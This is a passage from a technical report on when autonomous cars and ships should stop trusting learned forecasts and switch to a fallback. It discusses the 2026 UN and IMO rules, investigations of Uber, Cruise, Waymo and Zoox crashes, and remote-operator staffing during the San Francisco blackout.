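The guarantee holds only if the alarm comes no later than the fault and conditions resemble those in the calibration runs. After an alarm, the system can't return to normal operation. Stopping on the runway was safe because it was empty. A car would need a recovery set that accounts for other traffic, so stopping in a motorway lane would not be enough.

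### Slowing down before the fallback is needed

A safety layer that intervenes only at the last moment can make a car drive badly. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, studied this problem for a car approaching the top of a hill that might hide a stationary vehicle. Their solution is *contingency planning*, in which the planner takes the fallback into account when choosing its normal path.

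The planner builds a tree of possible paths covering the next five seconds. It keeps only paths that avoid collisions in the expected future, where nothing appears from behind the hill, and that would still let the car stop if something did appear. It then picks the path with the lowest total penalty for rough driving and departures from the target speed in the expected future.

In the simulation, the car could see 50 metres ahead at first but only 15 metres near the top. It could brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At its target speed of 15 metres per second, it would need 25.5 metres to stop, so near the top it would have to slow to about 11 metres per second to stop within the 15 metres it could see.

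The team compared three versions of the planner. The first made no allowance for hidden vehicles, so the car kept its speed and could not stop in time. The second added a safety layer, and the car drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, it sped up sharply until the safety layer intervened again. With the third, the contingency planner, the car slowed down early and could stop in time, so the safety layer never had to intervene.

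This simulation had a single lane with a hill whose shape the car knew in advance, and it assumed perfect perception of everything in view and correct reachable sets for everything hidden. Even so, it shows that much of the discomfort caused by a safety layer arises because the main planner doesn't account for that layer.

### Always keep a fallback, or wait for an alarm?

If the car always keeps a checked fallback, the uncertainty trigger becomes less critical. After a missed alarm, the car brakes later and harder, but it can still avoid the collision as long as the fallback's assumptions hold. Relying on the forecast until the monitor raises an alarm restricts the car less, but a harmful misprediction can go unnoticed until no fallback works.

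The main objection to always keeping a fallback is that it reduces performance. Sinha and colleagues say safety layers of this kind are designed with zero confidence in learned components, even though these components are usually reliable. Tests by Chakraborty and colleagues seem to support the objection. Always checking plans against physical limits flagged nearly half of the safe plans, about twice as many as checking only when confidence was low.

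Pek and Althoff's figure of 1.6% suggests that the penalty can be far lower, although busy junctions are a harder test. The two tests measured different things, and the designs also differ. Chakraborty and colleagues rejected a plan if any part of it entered the region, whereas Pek and Althoff check only a short part of the plan and the fallback after it, and use traffic rules to make the regions smaller. In TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff says that the safety layer caused no loss of driving performance in simulations. In a user study of adaptive cruise control, Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, found that it made passengers feel safer and more comfortable.

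In ordinary traffic, always keeping a fallback available is a stronger choice than relying on an uncertainty alarm. It would have prevented the left turn that an ensemble with low predicted uncertainty allowed, and no uncertainty score studied so far is accurate enough to offer the same protection. The alarm is more useful when the guarantee's assumptions fail, such as when a camera malfunctions or a driver breaks the rules.

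A driver running a red light, as in the tests by Janssen and colleagues, is one example. A car that always allowed for this would have to slow down at every green light, but if it never did, its guarantee would not cover the crash. A monitor could instead detect when a vehicle is approaching too fast to stop at its red light and enlarge the reachable set for that vehicle alone. The prediction software that Pek and Althoff use can already adjust to individual road users who break the rules, but it has to detect the violation before the time-to-react runs out.

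## What road and ship rules require of a fallback

Rules for automated cars and ships mostly cover what the vehicle must do once it can't continue as planned, and they leave it to the developer to show that its fallback is safe. They provide little guidance on when to stop relying on a forecast.

### The minimal risk condition

The usual road term for the state a fallback should reach is *minimal risk condition*. It comes from J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation and is published by the engineering body SAE International. According to a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), the version current in January 2022 essentially defines it as the state in which a vehicle stops "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". A level 3 system relies on a person to take over when prompted, while a level 4 or 5 system has to reach the minimal risk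 condition by itself.

*Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives a similar definition. Its examples of reasons for stopping are a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, departure from the operational design domain (ODD) and a driver who ignores a request to take over. They don't include an uncertain forecast. Waiting behind the line until an oncoming car has passed isn't a minimal risk condition, because the trip continues. Much of what an uncertainty gate does therefore counts as ordinary driving.

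The definition of "minimal risk condition" matters when the gate stops the car for good, but J3016 defines it loosely, letting it vary with the failure, the ODD and the circumstances. The Stanford commentary discusses whether stopping in a live traffic lane can qualify, and compares three cases: the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a blizzard blocks the road, or the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder.

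The commentary would accept a stop in the lane in the first two cases, because no driving system could have done better. In the third, the damaged system may have been unable to do better, but a working one could have driven the same car to the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. Without this distinction, a system that could only stop in its lane would qualify as level 4. The commentary concedes that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

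An uncertain forecast resembles the deer case. A car that stops in a motorway lane because its forecast is uncertain can still move, and the shoulder may be free. By the commentary's standard, that stop would be a failure of the driving system, even if it was the safest action left.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts with the same technical requirements.

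Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common text that countries can write into their own laws. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China, the European Union and Japan, and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a site that tracks vehicle rules. The text has no direct legal effect until a country adopts it nationally, according to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*. A country that declines to adopt it would give its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency.

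UN Regulation No. 185 would bind the countries that apply it, and they would recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July 2026. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect on about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. In early December 2026, neither text directly bound any manufacturer.

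Both texts rely on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, contrasts this with a single performance figure that every vehicle would have to meet. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test the vehicle and monitor it after sale. Within its ODD, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle-security company.

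### When a car must stop, and where

The UN rules use the term *mitigated risk condition* instead of minimal risk condition. AUTOCRYPT explains that some driving features require a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request. If that person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. A British paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists a collision, a fault, remote termination and leaving the ODD as other reasons for entering this condition, but not forecast uncertainty.

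In a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International stated that a car that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe place while obeying traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. The car can comply only if it detects that it has left. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, defines the ODD as the conditions in which a driving feature is designed to operate. Developers typically describe these by road type, weather and speed. The car may meet the tractor with a long trailer on an ordinary road on a clear day. It would then be inside its ODD while its predictor was far outside its training data, and a monitor that checked only the ODD would raise no alarm.

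The requirements set out when the car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it finishes, according to a further proposal on GlobalAutoRegs' page about end states. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking spot. But China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, requires level 3 systems to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

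According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 amendment added a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared to an annex table on fallback. Braking this gently lowers the risk of being hit from behind, but it has to start sooner, so a late alarm may leave too little room.

Manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the draft did not require a report if the car reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. The draft did not define an unsafe place. A gate could therefore needlessly stop cars in live lanes without causing a reportable failure under this rule. Regulators who want to find harmful false alarms will need other data, such as crash reports or complaints from emergency crews.

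Some of this may change. The British paper lists how to define the condition and how to assess its risks as open questions. The UN working group submitted a guidance document to the forum's November 2026 session.

### The MASS Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code applies to cargo ships. It is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" throughout. It aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and autonomous ships still have to follow the COLREGs.

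The Code separates the limits of one system from the limits of the whole ship.

| Term | Meaning in the Code |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The range in which a system can operate as intended |
| Operational envelope | The ship's operational capabilities and limitations |
| Degraded state | A deviation from normal operation that could lead to a fallback state |
| Fallback state | A predefined state for when the ship can't stay within its envelope |
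| Fallback response | The actions for entering that state, staying in it safely and recovering |
| Unsafe state | Operation outside the envelope without being in a fallback state, or beyond the system's capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident |

The envelope describes where the ship may operate, in what traffic and weather, and how people and software divide the work. It must also cover every degraded state the developer can reasonably foresee.

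A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state and, until it can return to normal operation, avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure or the marine environment. Developers should define and be able to test the response beforehand. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. This resembles Pek and Althoff's rule of always keeping a checked fallback, but their software rechecks the fallback in every planning cycle, while the Code relies on a risk assessment. If the ship goes beyond its predefined fallback states, its contingency plans apply.

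### A predictor outside its design domain

Suppose the design documents for the cargo ship's predictor limit it to merchant traffic with at most 15 vessels nearby, and 40 fishing boats spread out across the ship's route. Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD. The monitor counts the boats and reports that the predictor is outside its ODD.

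The ship stops relying on the learned forecast. It slows down, assumes that any boat might turn towards it and passes at a greater distance. Its radar, engine, steering and communications all work. If the developer has shown that the ship can navigate safely this way and has included this mode in the operational envelope, the ship remains within it. Paragraph 8.3.3 classifies this as a degraded state, so the ship does not have to enter a fallback state.

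If the radar also fails and the ship can no longer track the boats reliably, it has left its envelope and should enter a fallback state, such as holding its position in open water. If a strong current makes that impossible, the ship is in an unsafe state and needs its contingency plan.

An engineer would say that the gate switched to a fallback as soon as the ship slowed down for the fishing boats. In the Code's terms, the ship entered a fallback state only after the radar failed. Anyone writing the approval documents has to distinguish the two meanings. The Code isn't fully consistent, because paragraph 9.6.2 uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance, which is closer to what chapter 8 calls a degraded state.

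The boundary also depends on how the developer writes the envelope. If the envelope requires a working learned predictor, the fishing boats alone put the ship into a fallback state. A wider envelope causes fewer interruptions, but the developer must then show that the ship is safe in every degraded state the envelope includes.

In the original crossing example, the predictor wrongly forecast that a single ordinary merchant vessel in familiar waters would turn off towards the harbour. A design domain defined by area, weather and traffic density would include that situation. A monitor could easily check those limits, but it would find no violation. The developer could narrow the domain, for example by requiring low disagreement between several models, but this would also fail if all of them had learned the same mistake.

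### Collision avoidance under the Code

Chapter 16 covers the ship's actions both inside and outside its design domain. The navigation system should keep analysing the situation and predict how it will develop. It should change course or speed in good time, and base any avoiding action on an assessment of collision risk. The action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk, as it would if the cargo ship turned away from the vessel to starboard and into the path of a third ship.

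These provisions apply to the fallback as much as to normal navigation. If the navigation system fails, the crew or remote operators should still be able to operate the ship safely by other means. Chapter 7 adds that the risk assessment should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and that the protections should consist mainly of independent layers. A backup planner that used the same faulty radar as the learned predictor would be hard to defend as independent.

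### Human takeover and alerts

The Code places more responsibility on people than a driverless taxi service does. A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, though the master can be on shore if nobody is on board. Paragraph 8.7 requires crew or remote operators to be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions at any time. They should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation first, but the Code doesn't specify how much time is ample. An operator might need five minutes to make sense of busy traffic, and a ship at 12 knots covers a nautical mile in that time.

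The operator should be able to override the navigation system immediately, using a simple control that is independent of that system. But the operator still needs time to understand what the other vessels are doing, so the ship needs a safe way to continue in the meantime.

Chapter 13's examples of events that should trigger an alert include entering a fallback state, being unable to enter one when needed, and having a critical system that has exceeded its ODD or is about to. A system can warn in advance of limits such as wind speed or the edge of an approved area. Advance warning is much harder for an unfamiliar vessel, which may be unlike the predictor's training data from the moment it appears.

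The chapter also requires alert systems to keep the number of alerts low, with no more than one per situation where practicable. Even a fairly accurate gate could raise too many alerts to meet this requirement. If the ship updates its forecast for each vessel every two minutes, it makes 720 forecasts per vessel per day. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 20 vessels in range throughout the day, that is 144 false alarms, or one every ten minutes. Grouping repeated alarms about the same vessel would help, but an operator responsible for several ships could still have too many to examine.

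### What a designer has to justify

The MASS Code's chapters on operating limits, software, alerts and navigation do not require an uncertainty estimate or set a threshold for one, and they set no numerical limit on false alarms. Summaries of the UN road rules by NHTSA, Sidley and AUTOCRYPT mention no such provisions either, although a short summary could omit a detailed provision. In March 2026, China submitted several papers on uncertainty to the UN group on AI in vehicles, including one on managing it from prediction to planning, according to the list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

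A single legal threshold would make little sense, because uncertainty scores use different scales and the right threshold depends on how dangerous the fallback is. A limit on missed risks or false alarms would be more practical, but regulators would have to specify the traffic in which developers measure them. For now, developers have to choose the limits and defend them to whoever approves the vehicle.

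| Claim | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects when the predictor is unreliable | Miss rates for harmful mispredictions in the intended area of operation, including confident ones |
| The threshold is reasonable | Both error rates, and how often the fallback itself causes harm |
| The vehicle is safe without the learned forecast | Tests of the fallback, including faults that affect both planners |
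| A person can take over in time | Measured takeover times compared with the shortest warning |

For example, a developer might claim that the gate misses at most 5% of harmful mispredictions. Being 95% sure of this requires 59 harmful examples, which must resemble the cases the vehicle will meet. Near-crashes from one simulated junction would not be enough for a car that drives across a city.

Meeting that claim would not show that the vehicle is safe enough, because the comparison with a competent driver or a conventional ship applies to the whole vehicle, including its fallback.

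The evidence also has to stay current. The MASS Code calls for an additional survey after major modifications to an autonomous system, and retraining the predictor could count as a major modification. Car manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after sale. The European Commission has tested simple indicators for this purpose on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. Such indicators can reveal dangerous driving across a fleet, but they don't show whether a bad forecast caused it.

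In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine whether end-to-end driving networks need their own requirements. Japan argued that it is hard to see how these networks reach decisions and hard to find the cause of an accident.

### When the MASS Code becomes mandatory

The IMO (2026) published its timetable when it adopted the Code.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee re-establishes a working group to plan an experience-building phase |
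| 2028 | Work on the mandatory Code, using results from that phase |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption |
| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

The binding version will need a new chapter in SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. Until then, governments can try out the voluntary Code, which recommends that ships log enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions and keep the data for at least 30 days. If developers also log the uncertainty score and every gate decision, the IMO could check how often ships switched to a fallback, and how often they needed to, before deciding whether to set a limit.

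## Road vehicles: confident errors, delayed reactions and unnecessary stops

Because the rules leave developers to justify their own fallbacks, most public evidence about real cars comes from crash investigations and recall filings, which describe what the software predicted and what the car then did. The records discussed here don't include uncertainty scores over time, so nobody outside the companies can test an uncertainty trigger on the original data. But they show which warning signs were available and how much time was left to respond.

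### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It concluded that the probable cause was that the safety operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road and the system. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators.

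The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 71 km/h. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
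| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path |

The forecasts kept changing because of two design choices. First, the software assigned typical goals by object type. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of following the lane, but objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Second, the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time its classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road.

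At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then began what Uber called *action suppression*, a one-second pause in which it did not brake while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator during this pause. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

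After the pause, the software would apply maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Maximum braking could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. It was travelling at about 63 km/h when it hit her.

The pause was a bad idea, but removing it alone would not have prevented the crash. Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. The car was about 21 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. By a simple calculation, if it had started braking then within those limits, it would still have hit at about 57 km/h. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 40 km/h.

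An earlier response would have helped far more. The classification had changed three times by about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 72 metres away. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, well short of an emergency stop, would have stopped the car in about 58 metres. A gate triggered by repeated changes of classification could therefore have prevented the collision.

Such a gate might not be practical if classifications change often in ordinary traffic, and the record doesn't show how often they do. Distant objects can be ambiguous, and a car that slowed for all of them would hold up the traffic behind it. A plan-relevant monitor could ignore changes that don't affect the car's path. But a monitor that tracked past forecast errors might have failed here if it used the same object histories, because the software would have erased the evidence it needed.

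Checking the ODD would not have helped either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company allowed testing at night. Although the software had no goal for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, operators told the NTSB that they met them regularly.

The car also had an independent fallback, Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

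When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed action suppression, kept Volvo's braking switched on and made the software retain an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 72 km/h to 40 km/h, which makes that comparison less reassuring.

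### An articulated bus

Companies that discover a safety defect in their robotaxis file a recall report with NHTSA. The recall is often just a software update that the company has already installed.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how one of the company's robotaxis hit an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. The bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car. The car detected both sections of the bus at first, but then the rear section hid the front one. As the bus slowed down, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and ran into the bus at about 16 km/h, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*.

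Cruise doesn't mention the software's confidence in the filing. A suitable uncertainty estimate could plausibly have helped, because a forecast should become less certain the longer an object is out of sight. Suppose the front section was moving at 5 metres per second when it disappeared, and the bus could brake at 3 metres per second squared. After 1.5 seconds, its position would be uncertain by about 3.4 metres, which is enough to matter when the bus is close.

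The rear section was visibly slowing down, which was a more direct warning. A monitor that compared its motion with the forecast over half a second could have detected the difference. Even without a forecast, a rule to keep enough distance in case the visible part of the bus braked would have covered this case. Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". The company traced the fault to software released on 12 January 2023 and updated all 300 affected systems by 25 March.

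### The same towed pickup, twice

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The tow truck was in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. The car hit the pickup, but the tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was injured.

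Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to an incorrect forecast of the towed vehicle's motion. It doesn't give the predicted path or the level of confidence in it. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo finished updating them on 12 January 2024.

This case resembles the tractor with a long trailer. An ensemble or a monitor for unfamiliar scenes might have detected that the pickup's direction of travel didn't match the way it was facing, or that it persistently failed to follow in line behind the tow truck. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, so a gate could respond cautiously whenever it recognised one without disrupting much driving. Recognising it is harder, because the software might have treated the pickup as an ordinary vehicle and given it an ordinary forecast with low uncertainty.

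The second collision is an example of failures clustering across a fleet. The first contact could have prompted a warning to the other cars to keep away from the tow truck, but the cars would have needed a way to share it within minutes.

### A car that stopped in a driveway

The clearest example of a confident error is a Zoox robotaxi's collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. The robotaxi, which has no manual controls and was carrying no passengers, collided with a car that had edged out of a driveway. Zoox wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that the robotaxi may make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car will continue into the robotaxi's lane, plan its path around that prediction, and be unable to respond in time.

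According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right, predicting that the other car would move forward. The other driver instead stopped to let it pass. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car. Nobody was injured.

The software predicted the obvious danger, that the car in the driveway would pull out. The prediction was still harmful because the robotaxi chose to pass through the space that the car was predicted to vacate. Assuming that the other driver will act more aggressively is not enough to make a forecast safe. A planner has to check that its own path is safe whether or not the other car pulls out.

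Zoox's filing doesn't give a probability or explain how the software measured confidence. If the predictor's uncertainty score was low, as the wording suggests, a gate using that score would not have triggered. The predictions of an ensemble might have disagreed, but the filing contains no evidence on this. A plan that left room for the car to stop or pull out would have been a better safeguard, because it wouldn't have depended on detecting the error.

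Zoox also found that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). Two days after the collision, it resumed driverless service in areas with maximum speeds below that speed, and kept the robotaxis off faster routes in Las Vegas. This restriction was a crude fallback, but it worked without detecting each bad forecast. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles on 16 and 17 April.

### Unnecessary braking causes crashes too

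Making cars brake more readily would have helped in Tempe and San Francisco, but it can cause other collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise cars in December 2022. Cruise acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) that unexpected braking could increase the risk of being hit by someone following closely.

Cruise (2024) identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may have been related to unexpected braking. The company disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but filed the recall to close the investigation. It said updates to perception, prediction and planning had significantly reduced such braking. Without a matching count of unnecessary braking events, the collision count can't be used to estimate the chance that a false alarm causes a crash.

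In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car also braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind (Zoox, 2025).

These cases make Uber's concern about false alarms easier to understand. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's account doesn't link these rear-end collisions to unnecessary braking. Still, with so many of them, the rule for triggering fallback should weigh the risk to the driver behind as well as to the person in front.

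### Robust imitative planning

Another option is to choose a path that several models consider reasonable, instead of trusting one model or braking suddenly. Filos, Tigas and colleagues tested this in 2020 in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Their method, *robust imitative planning*, trains an ensemble on recordings of expert driving. Each model $k$ estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a path $y$ in a scene $x$. In its most cautious form, and leaving out the part that guides the car to its destination, the planner chooses

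$$y^\star = \arg\max_y \; \min_k \; \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

The cautious rule ranks paths by the lowest likelihood that any model gives them. Suppose three models give one path likelihoods of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, and all three give another path 0.2. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods favours the first path (−1.34 against −1.61). The cautious rule chooses the second, because its lowest likelihood is 0.2, compared with 0.05 for the first.

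The team tested the method in a driving simulator on unfamiliar roundabouts, hills, unusual turns and busy streets. It generally completed more drives than planners that relied on a single imitation model. But like any ensemble, it doesn't protect against a mistake that all its models have learned, such as assuming that objects in a traffic lane always follow the lane.

In 2021, Malinin, Band and colleagues used the method as a baseline in *Shifts*, a collection of datasets for testing models in conditions that differ from their training data. Its driving data was recorded on real roads by Yandex's self-driving cars, whereas earlier tests had used simulated roads. The training scenes were from Moscow in dry weather, and the test scenes included other places and rain or snow. *Centaur* later adjusted a planner during driving, without an expert.

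The 2020 work also included a version that requested help from an expert when the models disagreed, then learned from the expert's driving. Robotaxis similarly request advice from a remote operator, although the car doesn't usually learn from the answer immediately. In a real fleet, many cars may need the same few operators at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in these requests, and the resulting backlog led to delays that added to the congestion.

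Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests to operators rose far above normal, and operators took longer to respond. Some cars stayed at dark intersections until they received an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

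The Voice of San Francisco reported that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's product director for driving behaviour blamed the surge on the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals. The surge began around sunset, but Waymo didn't name darkness as a cause.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. Waymo cautioned that the count also included stops for congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and routine traffic conditions. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four signals the cars crossed, so the cars disrupted the city despite handling most signals correctly.

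SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave a more critical account after the hearing. It reported that the company had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that first responders handled at least two of these retrievals. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

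The agency also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. Waymo's figures are consistent with the retrieval count, since the company said that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously, which leaves at most about 63 for manual retrieval.

The city also had trouble reaching a person at Waymo. Its emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The outage had overloaded both the support the cars relied on and the hotline the city used to report cars that were in the way.

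The uncertainty was about whether to enter an intersection, and the trajectory predictor did not fail. No public document describes a numerical score or threshold behind the requests, but the rule had the same structure as an uncertainty gate because the car waited for a more reliable source when the system was uncertain. Waiting a few seconds at one dark signal does little harm. When hundreds of cars face the same problem, each extra request makes the others wait longer, so a false alarm causes more delay as the number of alarms rises.

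Cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS pointed out that clearing the gridlock might require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats every car separately. A standard test of one car at one dark intersection would not reveal this problem.

Waymo has since changed how the fleet responds to blackouts. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark an area as having a blackout. Cars in that area no longer need to ask for help at dark signals, Waymo's product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This removes the cause of the uncertainty, because a dark signal is easy to interpret once the car is notified of the outage. The change doesn't prepare the fleet for other problems that affect many cars at once, such as a flood or a failed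 map update.

### How many operators a fleet needs

A simple calculation shows how quickly requests can overwhelm a remote team. Suppose each request takes $s$ seconds of an operator's time and each of $N$ cars makes one every $T$ seconds. The average number of busy operators is

$$\frac{N s}{T}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 cars and requests that take 30 seconds.

| Time between requests from each car | Operators busy on average |
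|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4.2 |
| 30 minutes | 16.7 |
| 5 minutes | 100 |

In this example, about four operators are busy on a normal day, and a company might keep ten on duty to allow for busy periods. If every car starts requesting help every five minutes, the cars would make 200 requests a minute, but the ten operators could answer only 20.

A waiting car doesn't make another request, so the queue eventually stops growing, but the cars spend most of their time standing still. With 20 answers a minute for 1,000 cars, each car gets one about every 50 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and then waits for about 45. More than doubling the team to 25 would still leave each car waiting for about 15 minutes each time.

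Real staffing is in a similar range. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 cars on 17 February 2026. If every request took 30 seconds, those agents could answer one from each car about every 21 minutes. At the same handling time, the 829 cars in the outage area alone would have needed 83 agents if each car had asked every five minutes. The actual request rate and handling time are not public, so we can't reconstruct what happened in December from these figures.

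A company can keep trained operators in reserve, but it would need a great many to cover a citywide surge. Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper. For example, one operator could confirm that an intersection has lost power, and every car approaching it could use that answer. Operators could also prioritize cars blocking an ambulance, even if others had waited longer.

The vehicle's behaviour while waiting is just as important. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told US senator Edward Markey that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox wrote to the senator that it monitors how busy its operators are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Reducing the fleet before a queue forms is much easier than retrieving cars from blocked streets afterwards.

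### What triggers a request for help

The letters to Markey, from February and March 2026, are among the clearest public descriptions of how deployed cars handle uncertainty. They describe what triggers a fallback but don't give thresholds.

| Company | When the vehicle asks for help | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | In an ambiguous situation where more context may help | Keeps control and often resolves the question before an answer arrives |
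| Motional | In an ambiguous or novel situation | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop |
| Nuro | When it meets uncertainty or something unusual | Uses limited advice and can override it |
| May Mobility | When a proposed choice may fall outside its approved behaviour | Checks the operator's suggestion before following it |

Waymo says in its letter that a car may ask for help even when it can proceed confidently. A request therefore isn't always a sign of a poor forecast, and counting requests would overstate how often the car is unsure how to proceed. Waymo also says it doesn't use these requests for real-time collision avoidance. The car has to brake or steer by itself, because even an answer that arrives in a few seconds would be too late in most near-crashes.

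For the same reason, remote help would have done little to correct the Zoox car's forecast in Las Vegas. Remote help works better for a stationary car facing a strange road closure than for a moving car that has misjudged another driver.

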